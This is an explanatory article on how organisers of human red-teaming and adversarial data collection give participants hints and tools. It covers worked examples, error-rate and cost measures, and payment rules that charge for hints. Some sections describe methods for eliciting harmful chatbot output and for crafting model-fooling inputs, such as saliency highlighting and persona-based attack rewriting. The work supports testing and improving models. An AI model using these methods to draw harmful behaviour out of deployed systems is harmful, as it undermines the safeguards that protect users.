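# Assistance and hints in human red-teaming and adversarial data collection

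## How people are asked to find a model's errors, and where help enters

In adversarial data collection, people try to write inputs that an AI model, called the target model, gets wrong. An input is an adversarial example if the target model gets it wrong and people can confirm the correct answer. Developers use these examples to train a better model or to test the next one. In red-teaming, a closely related practice, people probe a system to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour, for instance by persuading a chatbot to write abuse. In both cases, the organiser often pays the workers and often gives them some help.

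Assistance is anything participants get beyond the task itself, such as a readout of the model's confidence, a draft question to edit or a list of topics to try. A hint is a single piece of assistance that points towards an answer or an attack. Hints can speed up the search for errors, but they can also steer it, so that the failures people find depend on the hints as well as on the model.

### One question, from passage to payment

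Suppose a participant sees this invented passage: "The ferry at Harlow Point opened in 1931. The army took the boat in 1940, and the crossing stayed shut until Ruth Lind bought a replacement in 1946." The participant is asked to write a question that has exactly one answer in the passage and that the target model will get wrong. The participant also marks the right answer.

She first writes "When did the ferry open?" The model returns "1931", which she immediately sees is right. She then writes "In which year could passengers cross again?" and marks "1946" as the answer. The model returns "1940". *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) decides whether this counts as an error by measuring the word overlap between the two answers, where identical answers score 100%. The model wins if the score is above 40%. The threshold is deliberately loose, so that a model that returns "New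 York City" does not lose when the participant marked "New York". Since "1940" and "1946" have no words in common, the participant wins.

Studies differ in what they do with attempts that fail to produce a model error. *Beat the AI* kept only the questions that the model got wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They let a writer try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds, and still added the attempts that the model got right to the training data. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, accepted every question and paid more for the ones that the model got wrong.

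A win is still provisional at this point. If the participant had written "When did the ferry start running?" and marked "1946", the model would probably have returned "1931", and the software would have recorded an error even though most readers would agree with the model. Validation is meant to catch such cases by having other people check that an example is correct and the failure is real. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had at least three workers label each example without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept an example if all three workers agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more had labeled it. *Beat the AI* required only one of three validators to give a matching answer. Even so, the share of questions that passed fell from 88% with the weakest target model to 83% with the strongest, and it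 is hard to say how much of that drop comes from bad questions and how much from difficult ones.

Bonuses usually depend on validation. Nie and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues and *Models in the Loop* all added a bonus to the basic rate only when an example had both beaten the model and passed the check. If beating the model were enough, the misleading ferry question would earn a bonus as well as the good one.

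The organiser then trains on the confirmed examples or sets them aside as a test. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of about a day each. After every round, they retrained the model on everything collected so far and gave writers the new version. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the loop into a public web platform for several language tasks. In a cheaper variant, people write without seeing any model, and software later discards the examples the model gets right. This also yields hard examples, but writers can't learn from the model's replies when planning their next attempt.

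### Labels, questions and conversations

In much crowdsourced annotation, workers label finished items, such as photographs or sentences, by picking an answer for each. The organiser can mix in gold questions, whose answers it already knows, and base pay on how workers answer them. When workers write the items themselves, nobody can prepare an answer key in advance. A bad hint then changes which items get written, whereas a bad hint to a labeller puts a wrong label on an item that would have been in the dataset anyway.

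With a chat model, there may be no answer key, even afterwards. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the success of the whole attempt from 0 to 4. Workers on the main platform earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The researchers supplied a short list of example topics but did not define "harmful" because they considered it too subjective. The task still follows the steps of the ferry task, except that the attacker is also the first judge of the attack.

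Kiela and colleagues restricted their platform, Dynabench, to tasks where a model's errors are easy to establish, and expected generated text to need further research. There are still few standards for judging such text. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners say human judgement is necessary for checking red-team results, but some hire crowdworkers while others turn to students or colleagues, and they have no shared criteria for choosing them. Red-teaming and adversarial data collection also overlap. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge that grew out of Dynabench and recruited diverse communities to expose weaknesses in text-to-image models.

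### What a confirmed error costs

Two measures recur in this literature. The validated model error rate is the share of written examples that people confirm as valid and that the target model gets wrong. Time per validated error is the working time spent for each confirmed failure. Suppose participants write 1,000 examples in 20 hours, and validation confirms 50 of them as model errors:

- validated model error rate = 50 / 1,000 = 5%
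- time per validated error = 20 hours / 50 = 24 minutes

Each example took 72 seconds to write, so a tool that slowed writers to 90 seconds but doubled the error rate to 10% would cut the time per validated error to 15 minutes. Speed per example is therefore a poor guide on its own. Published times also need care. *Models in the Loop* reports a median of 61.5 seconds per example, an error rate of 1.86% and a median of 4,863 seconds per validated error, but dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3,300 seconds. The main weakness of both the error rate and the time per validated error is that they ignore how varied or serious the errors are.

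Organisers add help mainly because unassisted participants (those working without the hint or tool under study) need more attempts and time to find errors in better models. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, each with a stronger target model than the last. The verified error rate fell from 18.3% to 8.1% in the second round, then rose to 8.6% in the third, while the mean time per verified example rose from 199 seconds to 355, then fell to 284. The partial recovery in the third round seems to come from new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, which are the fair comparison, the rate fell further, to 6.9%, at 337 seconds per verified example. In *Beat the AI*, participants beat the weakest of three models 59.4% of the time and the strongest 44.0%, though tasks against the strongest model took slightly less time than those against the middle one.

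The clearest evidence comes from Wallace and colleagues, who tested a fixed model and a regularly retrained one side by side. Over 20 rounds, the rate at which writers fooled the fixed model stayed roughly level, while their success rate against the retrained model fell, so tiredness or carelessness alone doesn't explain the decline.

The 1.86% in *Models in the Loop* comes from a still stronger question-answering model, and the 4,863 seconds per confirmed error is about 81 minutes. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that stricter validation may explain part of the gap from earlier results. Kiela and colleagues report that an example in *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1.00 to create and validate, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary datasets for the same kind of task. They expected the difference to grow as models improve.

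For chat models, the comparable evidence is about whether attacks succeed rather than how long they take. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds of model they tested showed no such trend. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that single-message attacks have become less effective as safety training has improved, and that qualified people are particularly scarce for languages such as Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Long exposure to harmful text can also distress red-teamers, which is a reason to give them help that doesn't apply to the ferry task.

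### Two ways to sort the help

The most direct source of assistance is the target model. Dynabench shows writers the model's prediction probabilities and, on request, saliency, an estimate of how strongly each word affects the output. A project on a classifier for injuries in fiction relied on hints of this sort. Help can also come from another model. The generative annotation assistants in *Models in the Loop* draft questions for the writer to edit. In the red-teaming interface from *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites an attack from the viewpoint of a persona the user has described. A hint computed from either source is a model-derived hint.

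Existing data can serve the same purpose with little effort. In one Dynabench task, on classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, some workers edited a real sentence from a review until the model failed. Their sentences were more linguistically diverse than those of workers who started from nothing. Organisers can also help through training, feedback and tips. The *Beat the AI* interface, for example, included an instruction to avoid reusing words from the paragraph. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from no examples to complete worked attacks.

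Participants also use their own tools, regardless of the study's design. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystrokes and a detector of synthetic text to estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task used a language model. Language models are unusually well suited to summarising, so the figure may not apply to adversarial writing. Still, an "unassisted" group may include people who had help without the organiser's knowledge.

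The other way to sort assistance is by the step it enters. In the ferry task this might look as follows.

| Step | What the participant gets | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A draft question: "Who bought the replacement?" | Another model, existing data, the participant's own tools |
| Edit | The words "cross again" highlighted, with a suggested substitute | Target model, another model |
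| Feedback | The model's answer, "1940", and its probability | Target model |
| Answer | The span "1946" already marked in the passage | Another model |

A starting text is a written or generated draft that participants may edit, accept or discard. The organiser's instructions come before all of these steps and can influence each one. In most of the studies above, even the comparison group sees the target model's answers, so its "unassisted" writers already have the kind of help listed in the feedback row.

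Designers may also want opposite things from an assisting model. In a talk for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Tongshuang Wu of Carnegie Mellon University distinguished models that do what the writer wants from models that counter the writer's biases. The first kind needs to be controllable, and the second needs its suggestions carefully reranked.

### Which failures come back

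Sample bias is a systematic difference between the failures people collect and the failures the collection was meant to represent. It can arise without hints. If the ferry writer notices that the model confuses dates, she can write dozens of valid questions about dates and be paid for all of them. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes this in Nie and colleagues' data. The first target model seems to have been weak on numbers, and a round collected against such a model ends up with many numerical examples. The mix of question types can also change. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, cite a finding that "what" and "how" questions dominate adversarial collections, while "who" and "when" questions are more typical of ordinary ones. *Beat the AI* also found fewer "when"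 questions, but it found fewer "how" questions too, so which types become more common probably depends on the model and the set-up.

How much this matters depends on what the examples are for. In training data, the problem can often be fixed. A model trained on the numerical examples should get better at numbers, so the next round's writers have to look for other errors. Kiela and colleagues note that training only on adversarial questions hurt performance on ordinary ones, and that mixing the two largely removed the problem. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, ordinary data produced the best models for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the models trained on data from the regularly updated loop made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than the models trained on ordinary data. The experiment used only ten passages, so the result may not hold at a larger scale.

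The skew does more harm in test data, because it directly affects the score. Sam Bowman of New York University argued at the same 2022 workshop that adversarial test sets can misrepresent the intended task and can arbitrarily lower the scores of systems that resemble the current best. Nie and colleagues' own results include an example. After training that included first-round adversarial data, a RoBERTa model scored 92.8% on an ordinary inference test and an older BERT model scored 91.3%. On the second-round test set, which writers had built to fool RoBERTa models of the same kind, RoBERTa scored 19.3% and BERT 32.6%. BERT's higher score there doesn't show that it reads better, because the test consists of examples that RoBERTa models got wrong.

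A safety assessment has a different problem, since readers tend to take an absence of reported failures as a sign that the model is safe. About 80% of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset came from roughly 50 of the workers, so the dataset largely reflects the topics and tricks of a few dozen people. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) observed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowds short of time return to areas where harmful output is easy to get, and that harder areas may go untested. A tool that produced more confirmed failures from the easy areas would not fix this. Their questions for organisers therefore include which automated tools support an exercise, why the organiser included them, and how the red team will use them.

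## Charging workers for hints

Most of the designs described so far offer help for free. An organiser can instead pay less for work done with a hint, so that people use hints only when they need them and the organiser can see who needs them. Researchers developed the theory of this pricing for labelling, where workers answer ready-made questions and the organiser can hide gold questions among them.

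### Paying workers to skip or reconsider

Workers who earn a fixed sum per answer will guess when they don't know, and the guesses end up in the data. To discourage this, *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes an "I'm not sure" button and a payment rule that makes it worth pressing.

In their example, a task contains three gold questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each gold question the worker gets right, stays the same for each one she skips, and drops to zero if she gets any wrong. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents. If she is 60% sure of an answer, giving it multiplies her expected reward by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while skipping multiplies it by 1, so she should answer. If she is only 40% sure, answering multiplies it by 0.8, so she should skip. She doesn't know which questions are gold, so she has to treat them all this way. To set a confidence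 threshold t other than 50%, the requester multiplies the reward by 1/t instead of 2 for each correct gold answer.

A payment rule is incentive-compatible if workers expect to earn the most by doing what the requester wants, which here means answering when they are more than t sure and skipping otherwise. Many rules have this property. Shah and Zhou added a weak condition, the no-free-lunch axiom, under which a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets only the minimum payment. They proved that the multiplying rule is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies it. The key step is that a worker who is exactly t sure must expect the same pay from answering as from skipping, because otherwise she would switch from skipping to answering at a different level of confidence.

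Paying nothing after a single mistake is harsh, but it makes guessing unprofitable. On questions with two options, a rule that adds up rewards to the same 80-cent maximum would pay a random guesser 40 cents on average, while the multiplying rule pays 10. In preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Shah and Zhou found that errors fell significantly at the same or lower cost, across more than 900 pairs of workers and tasks. The drawback is that skipped questions, which are usually the hard ones, stay unlabelled.

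Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, tried instead to get better answers from workers. A worker first answers every question, then sees a reference answer, which may be wrong, and can change her answer. The reference answer is a kind of hint, but every worker sees it for free. The payment has to discourage both random answers in the first stage and plain copying in the second. Shah and Zhou tested the idea in numerical simulations. In their reply to reviewers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they acknowledged that a worker whose confidence is close to one half may have an incentive to take one action or the other.

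### A hint button with a price

In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) replaced the skip button with a hint button, an idea from the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* In their running example, a worker sees two bridges and has to say which is the Sydney Harbour Bridge. In the main stage, she can pick A or B straight away. If she is unsure, she presses the button and enters the hint stage, where she reads that the bridge has a pair of concrete pylons at each end of its arch and then has to choose.

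The model uses two numbers. T is the confidence that a worker is assumed to have, at a minimum, once she has read the hint. The uncertainty margin, ε, sets when she should ask for it: she should answer directly if she is at least 1/2 + ε sure of either option, and take the hint otherwise. Han and colleagues set T at 0.75 in their experiments and derive the margin from it:

ε = T − √(T² − 1/4) = 0.75 − √0.3125 = 0.191

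A worker who is at least 69.1% sure should therefore answer directly, and everyone else should press the button.

Han and colleagues charge workers for hints because they want to identify good workers as well as collect correct labels, so that they can give those workers' labels more weight and pay them better. Strong workers would also read a free hint, but Han and colleagues reason that they will mostly do without one if it costs something, which makes low hint use a sign of quality. They acknowledge that a requester who only wanted more correct labels could show the hint to everyone.

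Each answer to a gold question has one of four outcomes, and each outcome has a factor:

| Outcome | Factor | At T = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no hint | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, after the hint | (1/2 − ε) / (2T − 1) | 0.618 |
| Wrong, no hint | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, after the hint | 0 | 0 |

The worker's bonus is the maximum bonus multiplied by the factor for each gold question, and she gets it on top of any fixed minimum payment. With three gold questions and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, a worker who gets all three right but needs one hint earns 80 × 0.618 = 49 cents. If she needs three hints, she earns 19 cents. As in Shah and Zhou's rule, one wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero.

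Han and colleagues also adapt the no-free-lunch axiom, in two versions. Under the mild version, a worker earns no bonus if each of her answers to the gold questions is wrong or based on a hint, unless she used hints on all of them and got them all right. The harsh version drops that exception. With a single gold question, it would pay nothing for a correct answer after a hint, so nobody would have a financial reason to ask for one. They conclude that no incentive-compatible rule can satisfy the harsh version, and claim that their payment rule is the only incentive-compatible one that satisfies the mild version.

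### What the proofs establish

Han and colleagues state these results without proofs in the preprint but include the proofs in the journal version. The proofs support a weaker claim than the word "incentive-compatible" suggests.

Call the pay for a correct direct answer d and the pay for a correct hinted answer h, with nothing for a wrong answer. The price comes from two limits on the ratio d/h:

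(1 − 2ε) / 2ε ≤ d/h ≤ (2T − 1) / (1/2 − ε)

At T = 0.75 and ε = 0.191, both sides equal 1.618, so h has to be 0.618 of d. This price is unique only because Han and colleagues choose the smallest possible margin. A smaller margin would make the two limits contradict each other, and a larger one would allow a range of prices. At ε = 0.25, for example, a hinted answer could be worth anything from half as much as a direct one to almost as much.

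Han and colleagues assume the lower limit to encourage direct answers from confident workers, and do not derive it from what a worker would earn. They do derive the upper limit from expected pay, but they use an odd comparison. For a worker who should choose A, they write expected pay as a weighted sum of direct and hinted pay, with weights of 1/2 − ε and 2ε, and require this sum to be larger for a worker who answers A than for one who answers B. They never compare what she would earn by answering a question directly with what she would earn by taking its hint.

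The rule guarantees that a worker does best by giving the answer she believes, with or without a hint, and that she earns more for a correct answer without one. This doesn't imply that an unsure worker should take a hint.

That is easy to check. Suppose a correct direct answer is worth 100 cents and the worker has no idea which bridge is which:

- guess: 0.5 × 100 = 50 cents
- take the hint: 0.75 × 61.8 = 46 cents

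If the worker considers only her expected pay, she should guess rather than take the hint. This is also true with several gold questions, because the bonus is a product with one factor per question, and a hint gives a smaller factor on average than a guess. With three gold questions, guessing every time earns 12.5% of the maximum bonus on average, and taking every hint earns 10%.

T is a minimum, so a particular hint may be better than this. The guesser should buy if the hint makes her more than 81% sure, since 0.5 / 0.618 = 0.809. But for some workers no hint is worth buying. Under the model, everyone below 69.1% should press the button. Yet a worker who is 65% sure expects 65 cents from answering directly, and only 61.8 cents with a hint that reveals the answer.

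The trouble gets worse as the hints improve:

| T | Model says take the hint if less sure than | Factor for a correct hinted answer | Expected pay with the hint | Expected pay from a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 73.5% | 0.884 | 57 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.75 | 69.1% | 0.618 | 46 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.90 | 65.2% | 0.435 | 39 cents | 50 cents |

Under the formula, better hints cost so much more that the buyer ends up worse off. Buying a hint beats guessing by coin flip only if T is below about 0.707. This also undermines the reason for charging, because if guessers do better by answering directly, low hint use no longer distinguishes them from workers who know the answer.

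One defence of the 0.618 price is that real workers might buy hints that lower their expected payment. A cautious worker may prefer a 75% chance of 62 cents to a 50% chance of a dollar, especially when one mistake loses her all her pay. That may well be true, but Han and colleagues can't use this defence in their theory because they assume that workers maximise their expected payment.

### A price that leaves the worker indifferent

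A better price follows from the step that Shah and Zhou used for skipping. Take a worker who is p sure of her answer and would be T sure after the hint, and let c be the factor for a correct hinted answer. Answering directly brings her p and taking the hint brings her c × T, in units of the full reward. She is indifferent when the two are equal:

c = p / T

Anyone less sure than p then gains by taking the hint, and anyone more sure gains by answering directly. With T at 0.75, the factor has to be above 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.667 before even a pure guesser gains by taking the hint. The model is meant to get everyone less than 69.1% sure to take it, which would require a factor of 0.691 / 0.75 = 0.921, or a discount of about 8%. Han and colleagues' formula takes off 38%.

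The requester can choose any cut-off this way; a factor of 0.8, for instance, puts it at 60%. The same calculation shows when a cut-off makes no sense. For T = 0.65, under the formula for the margin, workers who are 70% sure would take a hint that may leave them only 65% sure, and the requester would have to pay them more for a hinted answer than for a direct one.

The derivation assumes that all workers who follow the hint end up equally accurate. This holds if the hint points to the right answer 75% of the time regardless of what the worker already believes, because anyone less than 75% sure should then follow it. But a real hint, such as the line about concrete pylons, will help a person who can pick out a pylon in a photograph more than a person who can't, so the requester would have to measure accuracy with and without the hint before setting the price. Reading the hint also takes time,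 which is a reason to make the discount even smaller.

### The results on Mechanical Turk

Han and colleagues tested their design on three tasks. In the first, workers decided whether each of 30 photographs showed the Sydney bridge. In the second, they sorted 100 photographs of dogs into four breeds, with a table of features such as "prick ears" as the hint. In the third, they typed out 10 short speech clips, and the hint was up to four keywords from a speech-recognition tool. Because a model produces these keywords, a worker who trusts a wrong one may copy the model's mistake.

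Hints cost workers less in these experiments than under the theorem. For the bridge task, the bonus started at 9.15 cents and grew by 50% for each correct direct answer and by 30% for each correct hinted answer. Han and colleagues had applied the 0.618 to the raise (0.618 × 50% is about 30%), whereas in the theorem it applies to the whole multiplier, 1.50. The ratio between a hinted and a direct answer was therefore 1.30 / 1.50 = 0.87. A worker who got three gold questions right with three hints received about 20 cents, against 31 cents without hints. Under the theorem's price she would have received about 7 cents.

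This changed the incentive. A guess on a gold question multiplied the expected bonus by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and a hint that made the worker 75% sure multiplied it by 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.98. Buying a hint was now the better choice for anyone less than 65% sure, which is close to the model's cut-off. The discounts in the other two tasks were also mild, with ratios of 0.86 and 0.81. The experiments therefore tested a reasonable price, but not the one in the uniqueness theorem.

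Han and colleagues compared their design with a baseline, which had no hints and added up rewards, and with Shah and Zhou's skip rule. These are the shares of questions that workers completed:

| Task | Baseline | Skip rule | Hint button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 100.0% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Dogs | 99.7% | 58.2% | 99.9% |
| Speech | 58.3% | 30.0% | 75.0% |

Under the skip rule, workers on the speech task made very few errors, but most of them had skipped the difficult clips and typed out a few easy ones, as critics of the rule had feared. In all three tasks, the share of correct answers was higher with the hint button than under either alternative. Han and colleagues also combined the labels of five to ten workers by majority vote for the bridges and the dogs, and the combined labels had fewer errors with the hint button at every group size. Average pay per worker with the hint button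 was below the baseline and about the same as under the skip rule.

The results are good evidence that hints help, but it's hard to say what the price contributed, because no group had free hints. Information about pylons and ears would presumably help people label bridges and dogs whatever it cost.

To test whether hint use identifies good workers, Han and colleagues ranked workers by how often they used hints, multiplied the votes of the 20% who used them least by 1.8 and those of the 20% who used them most by 0.2, and took the majority vote again. With ten workers, the error fell from 16.7% to 11.7% on bridges and from 4.5% to 4.0% on dogs. With five workers, it fell from 38.3% to 30.0% on bridges and from 12.5% to 12.0% on dogs. These improvements are small in absolute terms. There were only 30 bridges, so five percentage points is one and a half photographs (a tie counts as a fraction),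 and half a point on the dogs is half a photograph. Han and colleagues suggest that the dog hints were so informative that weak workers caught up with strong ones. If so, the better a hint works, the less a requester can learn about workers from whether they used it.

### Clues that cost the solver points

The best-developed example of charging for hints in adversarial writing is a game, described in *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021). Google employees wrote true and false claims based on Wikipedia pages and tried to trick each other with them, to create a dataset for training and testing fact-checking systems. The game charges the solver, not the writer, for hints.

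A solver, whom the researchers call a voter, sees two claims by other players and must pick the false one. She starts with up to 120 points and loses one for every second that passes. She can ask for evidence one passage at a time, and each passage takes away another 30 points. If she picks the false claim, she keeps the remaining points and the players who wrote the claims get the points she lost. For example, if she starts with 120 points, thinks for 20 seconds, asks for two passages and picks correctly, she keeps 40 points and the writers get 20 + 60 = 80. If she picks the wrong claim, nobody gets any of these points.

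That last rule takes the place of an answer key. If authors earned points for every fooled voter, they could write claims that are impossible to judge, or mark true claims as false. Instead, they earn the most points when voters eventually judge a claim correctly after seeing a lot of evidence. Voters who play to win therefore also check the claim. Authors earn extra points when voters like a claim, which is meant to keep the claims interesting. The points were not money, and any pay players received did not depend on speed or accuracy.

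Charging for evidence also makes the amount voters buy a measure of how hard a claim is, because they have a reason not to ask for more than they need. If evidence were free, many would presumably read all of it. The measure is imperfect, though. The claims that people found hardest typically relied on what the researchers call diversion, where the wording leads a search system to passages about the right subject that don't settle the question. For example, a claim about a baseball player's later career used his nickname, and the search returned the story of the nickname. When a voter buys four useless passages, the point total can't separate the difficulty of the claim from the failure of the search system.

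The writers also got free help. As they typed a claim, the interface showed which passages a simple search system would retrieve for it and highlighted the words that produced the matches. Writers could then reword the claim until the passage that settled whether it was true was no longer at the top of the list. A labelling scheme in the style of Han and colleagues would charge for this kind of model-derived hint, but the organisers had no reason to, since they wanted every writer to use it.

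The game produced 12,968 claims, and voters picked wrongly 20.4% of the time. The researchers looked for claims that voters consistently solved without any evidence, and found none. They also looked for claims that were too hard, using an estimate that starts every claim with four imaginary correct votes and one wrong one, so that a single wrong vote doesn't put it below the cut-off of one half. A claim with four real votes, all wrong, would score 4/9 and fall below the cut-off. Twenty-five claims fell below it, and only three of them turned out to be incorrect.

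Eisenschlos and colleagues tested how hard the game's claims were for machines by comparing them with FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset written by crowdworkers. A classifier that saw only the claim, without evidence, was right 79.1% of the time on FEVER and 61.9% on the game's claims, where guessing gives about 50%. The game's claims had fewer telltale phrases like "did not" and "is only", which often mark a false claim in FEVER. With the correct evidence supplied, a standard language model scored 93.3% on FEVER and 78.1% on the game's claims. When the system also had to find the evidence, its best score on the game's claims was 64.2%.

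The researchers also read 50 claims that both people and the model had gotten wrong. About a quarter depended on the order or timing of events and another quarter on some other inference, such as working out from a list of Disney resorts in Asia that there are more than two outside the United States. Another 22% were paraphrases and 16% were diversions. Two of the 50 had the wrong label and two lacked necessary evidence.

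So the game produces hard and mostly valid claims, but it is unclear whether charging for evidence is the reason. The game also differed from FEVER in its writers and task, and it added a highlighter for authors and a live opponent. Eisenschlos and colleagues did not run a version with free clues.

### Pricing help for people who write attacks

Neither scheme transfers directly to people trying to break a model, mainly because they write their own items, so the organiser has no gold questions to base their pay on. The organiser has to wait for validation instead, and validators sometimes reject good examples.

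This makes the multiplying rules dangerous. In *Beat the AI*, the question-answering study described earlier, 83% to 88% of the questions that beat the model passed validation. If an organiser checked three of a writer's questions and paid nothing unless all three passed, a typical writer would lose her whole bonus between 32% and 43% of the time. The rule would be unworkable if it applied to attempts instead of confirmed errors. Fewer than 2% of unassisted attempts against the strong model in *Models in the Loop* led to a confirmed error, and a writer who loses everything after one failed attempt will soon stop experimenting.

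Confidence also means something different in adversarial writing. A labeller has to answer before she learns whether she was right, and the payment is designed to make her report her doubts honestly. A writer usually sees the model's reply within seconds and can try again, so she has little doubt to report, and she loses time when an attempt fails. Low hint use is also no longer a sign of quality, because the writer who gets the most out of a tool may be the best one on the team.

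The idea of an indifference price still works if time takes the place of confidence. Suppose a confirmed failure takes 20 minutes to find without a tool and 13 minutes with it, and the bonus for an unassisted failure is $10:

- unassisted: 60 / 20 = 3 failures an hour, or $30
- assisted, full bonus: 60 / 13 = 4.6 failures an hour, or $46
- assisted, 0.65 of the bonus: 4.6 × $6.50 = $30 an hour

The factor is the ratio of the two times, 13 / 20 = 0.65. At that rate the average writer earns the same per hour with or without the tool, and the organiser gets each assisted failure for 35% less. At the full bonus, the writer keeps the whole benefit of the tool and earns 54% more per hour. Any rate between these two splits the gain between the writer and the organiser.

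A single rate affects writers differently, depending on how much time the tool saves them. A writer who needs 12 minutes alone and 11 with the tool has a ratio of 0.92, so she would lose by using it at a rate of 0.65. One who needs 40 minutes alone and 16 with the tool has a ratio of 0.4 and would use it every time. The rate therefore encourages the people the tool helps most to use it, which is roughly what Han and colleagues wanted from their hint button. But assisted and unassisted failures then come from different people, so any later comparison of the two sets will reflect differences between the writers as well as the effect of the tool.

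Equal hourly pay also doesn't account for how useful the failures are to the organiser. If assisted failures resemble each other and the organiser already has plenty of them, a factor below 0.65 would shift effort towards unassisted work. If the hint is a list of untried topics, the organiser may want to pay extra for using it, with a factor above 1.

Any discount also gives writers a reason to hide that they had help. The organiser can log the use of a tool built into the interface, but not of a chatbot in another browser tab, and the study of crowdworkers mentioned earlier suggests that many already use one. At 0.65, a writer who finds failures with an outside tool and submits them as unassisted still earns the full bonus, so the discount may push writers from the built-in tool to one the organiser can't see.

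## Hints that show what sways the model

A writer who edits a text to change a model's output must choose which words to change and what to replace them with. An organiser can help with both choices by computing hints from the target model as the writer types. Saliency highlighting marks the words that most affect the output. A ranked menu lists possible replacements in order of how far each would move the model's score. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used target models that were tiny by today's standards, so their success rates and times are mostly of historical interest. There has been less change in how the tools work and how hard it is to measure their benefit.

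### Trivia questions with the evidence highlighted

In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues built an early tool of this kind for Quizbowl, a trivia contest between school and university teams. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that run from obscure to obvious, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The question writers were enthusiasts who already wrote for tournaments, and they competed for prizes.

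A writer chose an answer, then typed a question for it. As she typed, the interface updated a list of the model's five best guesses, showed where in the question the model first got the answer right, and highlighted the words that influenced its guess. She tried to make the model answer incorrectly, or at least delay its correct answer, but she could give up and submit any question she liked.

In one example, the answer is the composer Johannes Brahms. The writer's first sentence names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the music behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the model answers correctly. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so she describes him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead. The model then guesses Chopin. Later it recognises the title of the *Variations*, so she gives it in German. A knowledgeable player could still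 answer the question.

The writers attacked two models. One was a search system that matched words in the question against stored text, and its highlights were simply the matching words. The other was a small neural network, whose highlights came from a formula:

importance of word i = (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here f is the model's score for its answer, and vᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the model. The derivative measures how sensitive the score is to those numbers, so the product estimates how much the score would fall if the word were removed. The method is fast because one calculation covers every word, but it estimates each word's effect separately. If two clues are each enough to reveal the answer, removing only one changes the score little, so both may get low estimates.

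The edit logs show that the highlights worked well against the search system. One author replaced a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola", and the system's answer changed from "conic section" to "sphere". The highlights were sometimes less effective against the neural network. An author writing about the politician Huey Long replaced one highlighted phrase after another, but the network kept answering "Huey Long", perhaps because the clues were redundant, and the author gave up.

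In interviews, several authors said the tool helped most by exposing stock clues, which recur across many questions. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognised it immediately. An author could learn this from the model's early answer, without any highlighting.

### How the trivia questions held up

The 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them, mixed with 60 ordinary ones, to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and they answered the adversarial questions earlier. The models did much worse. A third model, which no author had seen, fell from 54.1% accuracy on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the first batch of adversarial ones. The best Quizbowl system of the time had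 beaten a team of experts 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost to a comparable team 300 to 30 on questions aimed at the search system.

It also mattered which model the hints came from. Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural models, but those written against the neural network left the search system largely unaffected. To beat the search system, writers had to remove names that it could match, and the neural models seem to have relied on the same names. The neural network also had separate weaknesses. In a question about Tiananmen Square, a joke clue about "the history of shaving" stopped it from recognising another clue that it had handled before. Additions like this had little effect on the search system.

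Because every author saw both the guesses and the highlights, the study can't show how much the highlights added. Its questions have also lost much of their difficulty for models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, scored four datasets by how much more likely skilled people were than skilled models to answer correctly, with a penalty for questions on which experts disagreed and a bonus for questions that separated strong players from weak ones. The Trick Me questions scored highest against the models of 2020, but their score fell sharply over the next four years, to 0.13. The claims from the *Fool Me Twice* game have scored below zero since 2022, meaning models found them easier than people did. The newest models in the comparison were from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, so today's models would probably find both sets easier still.

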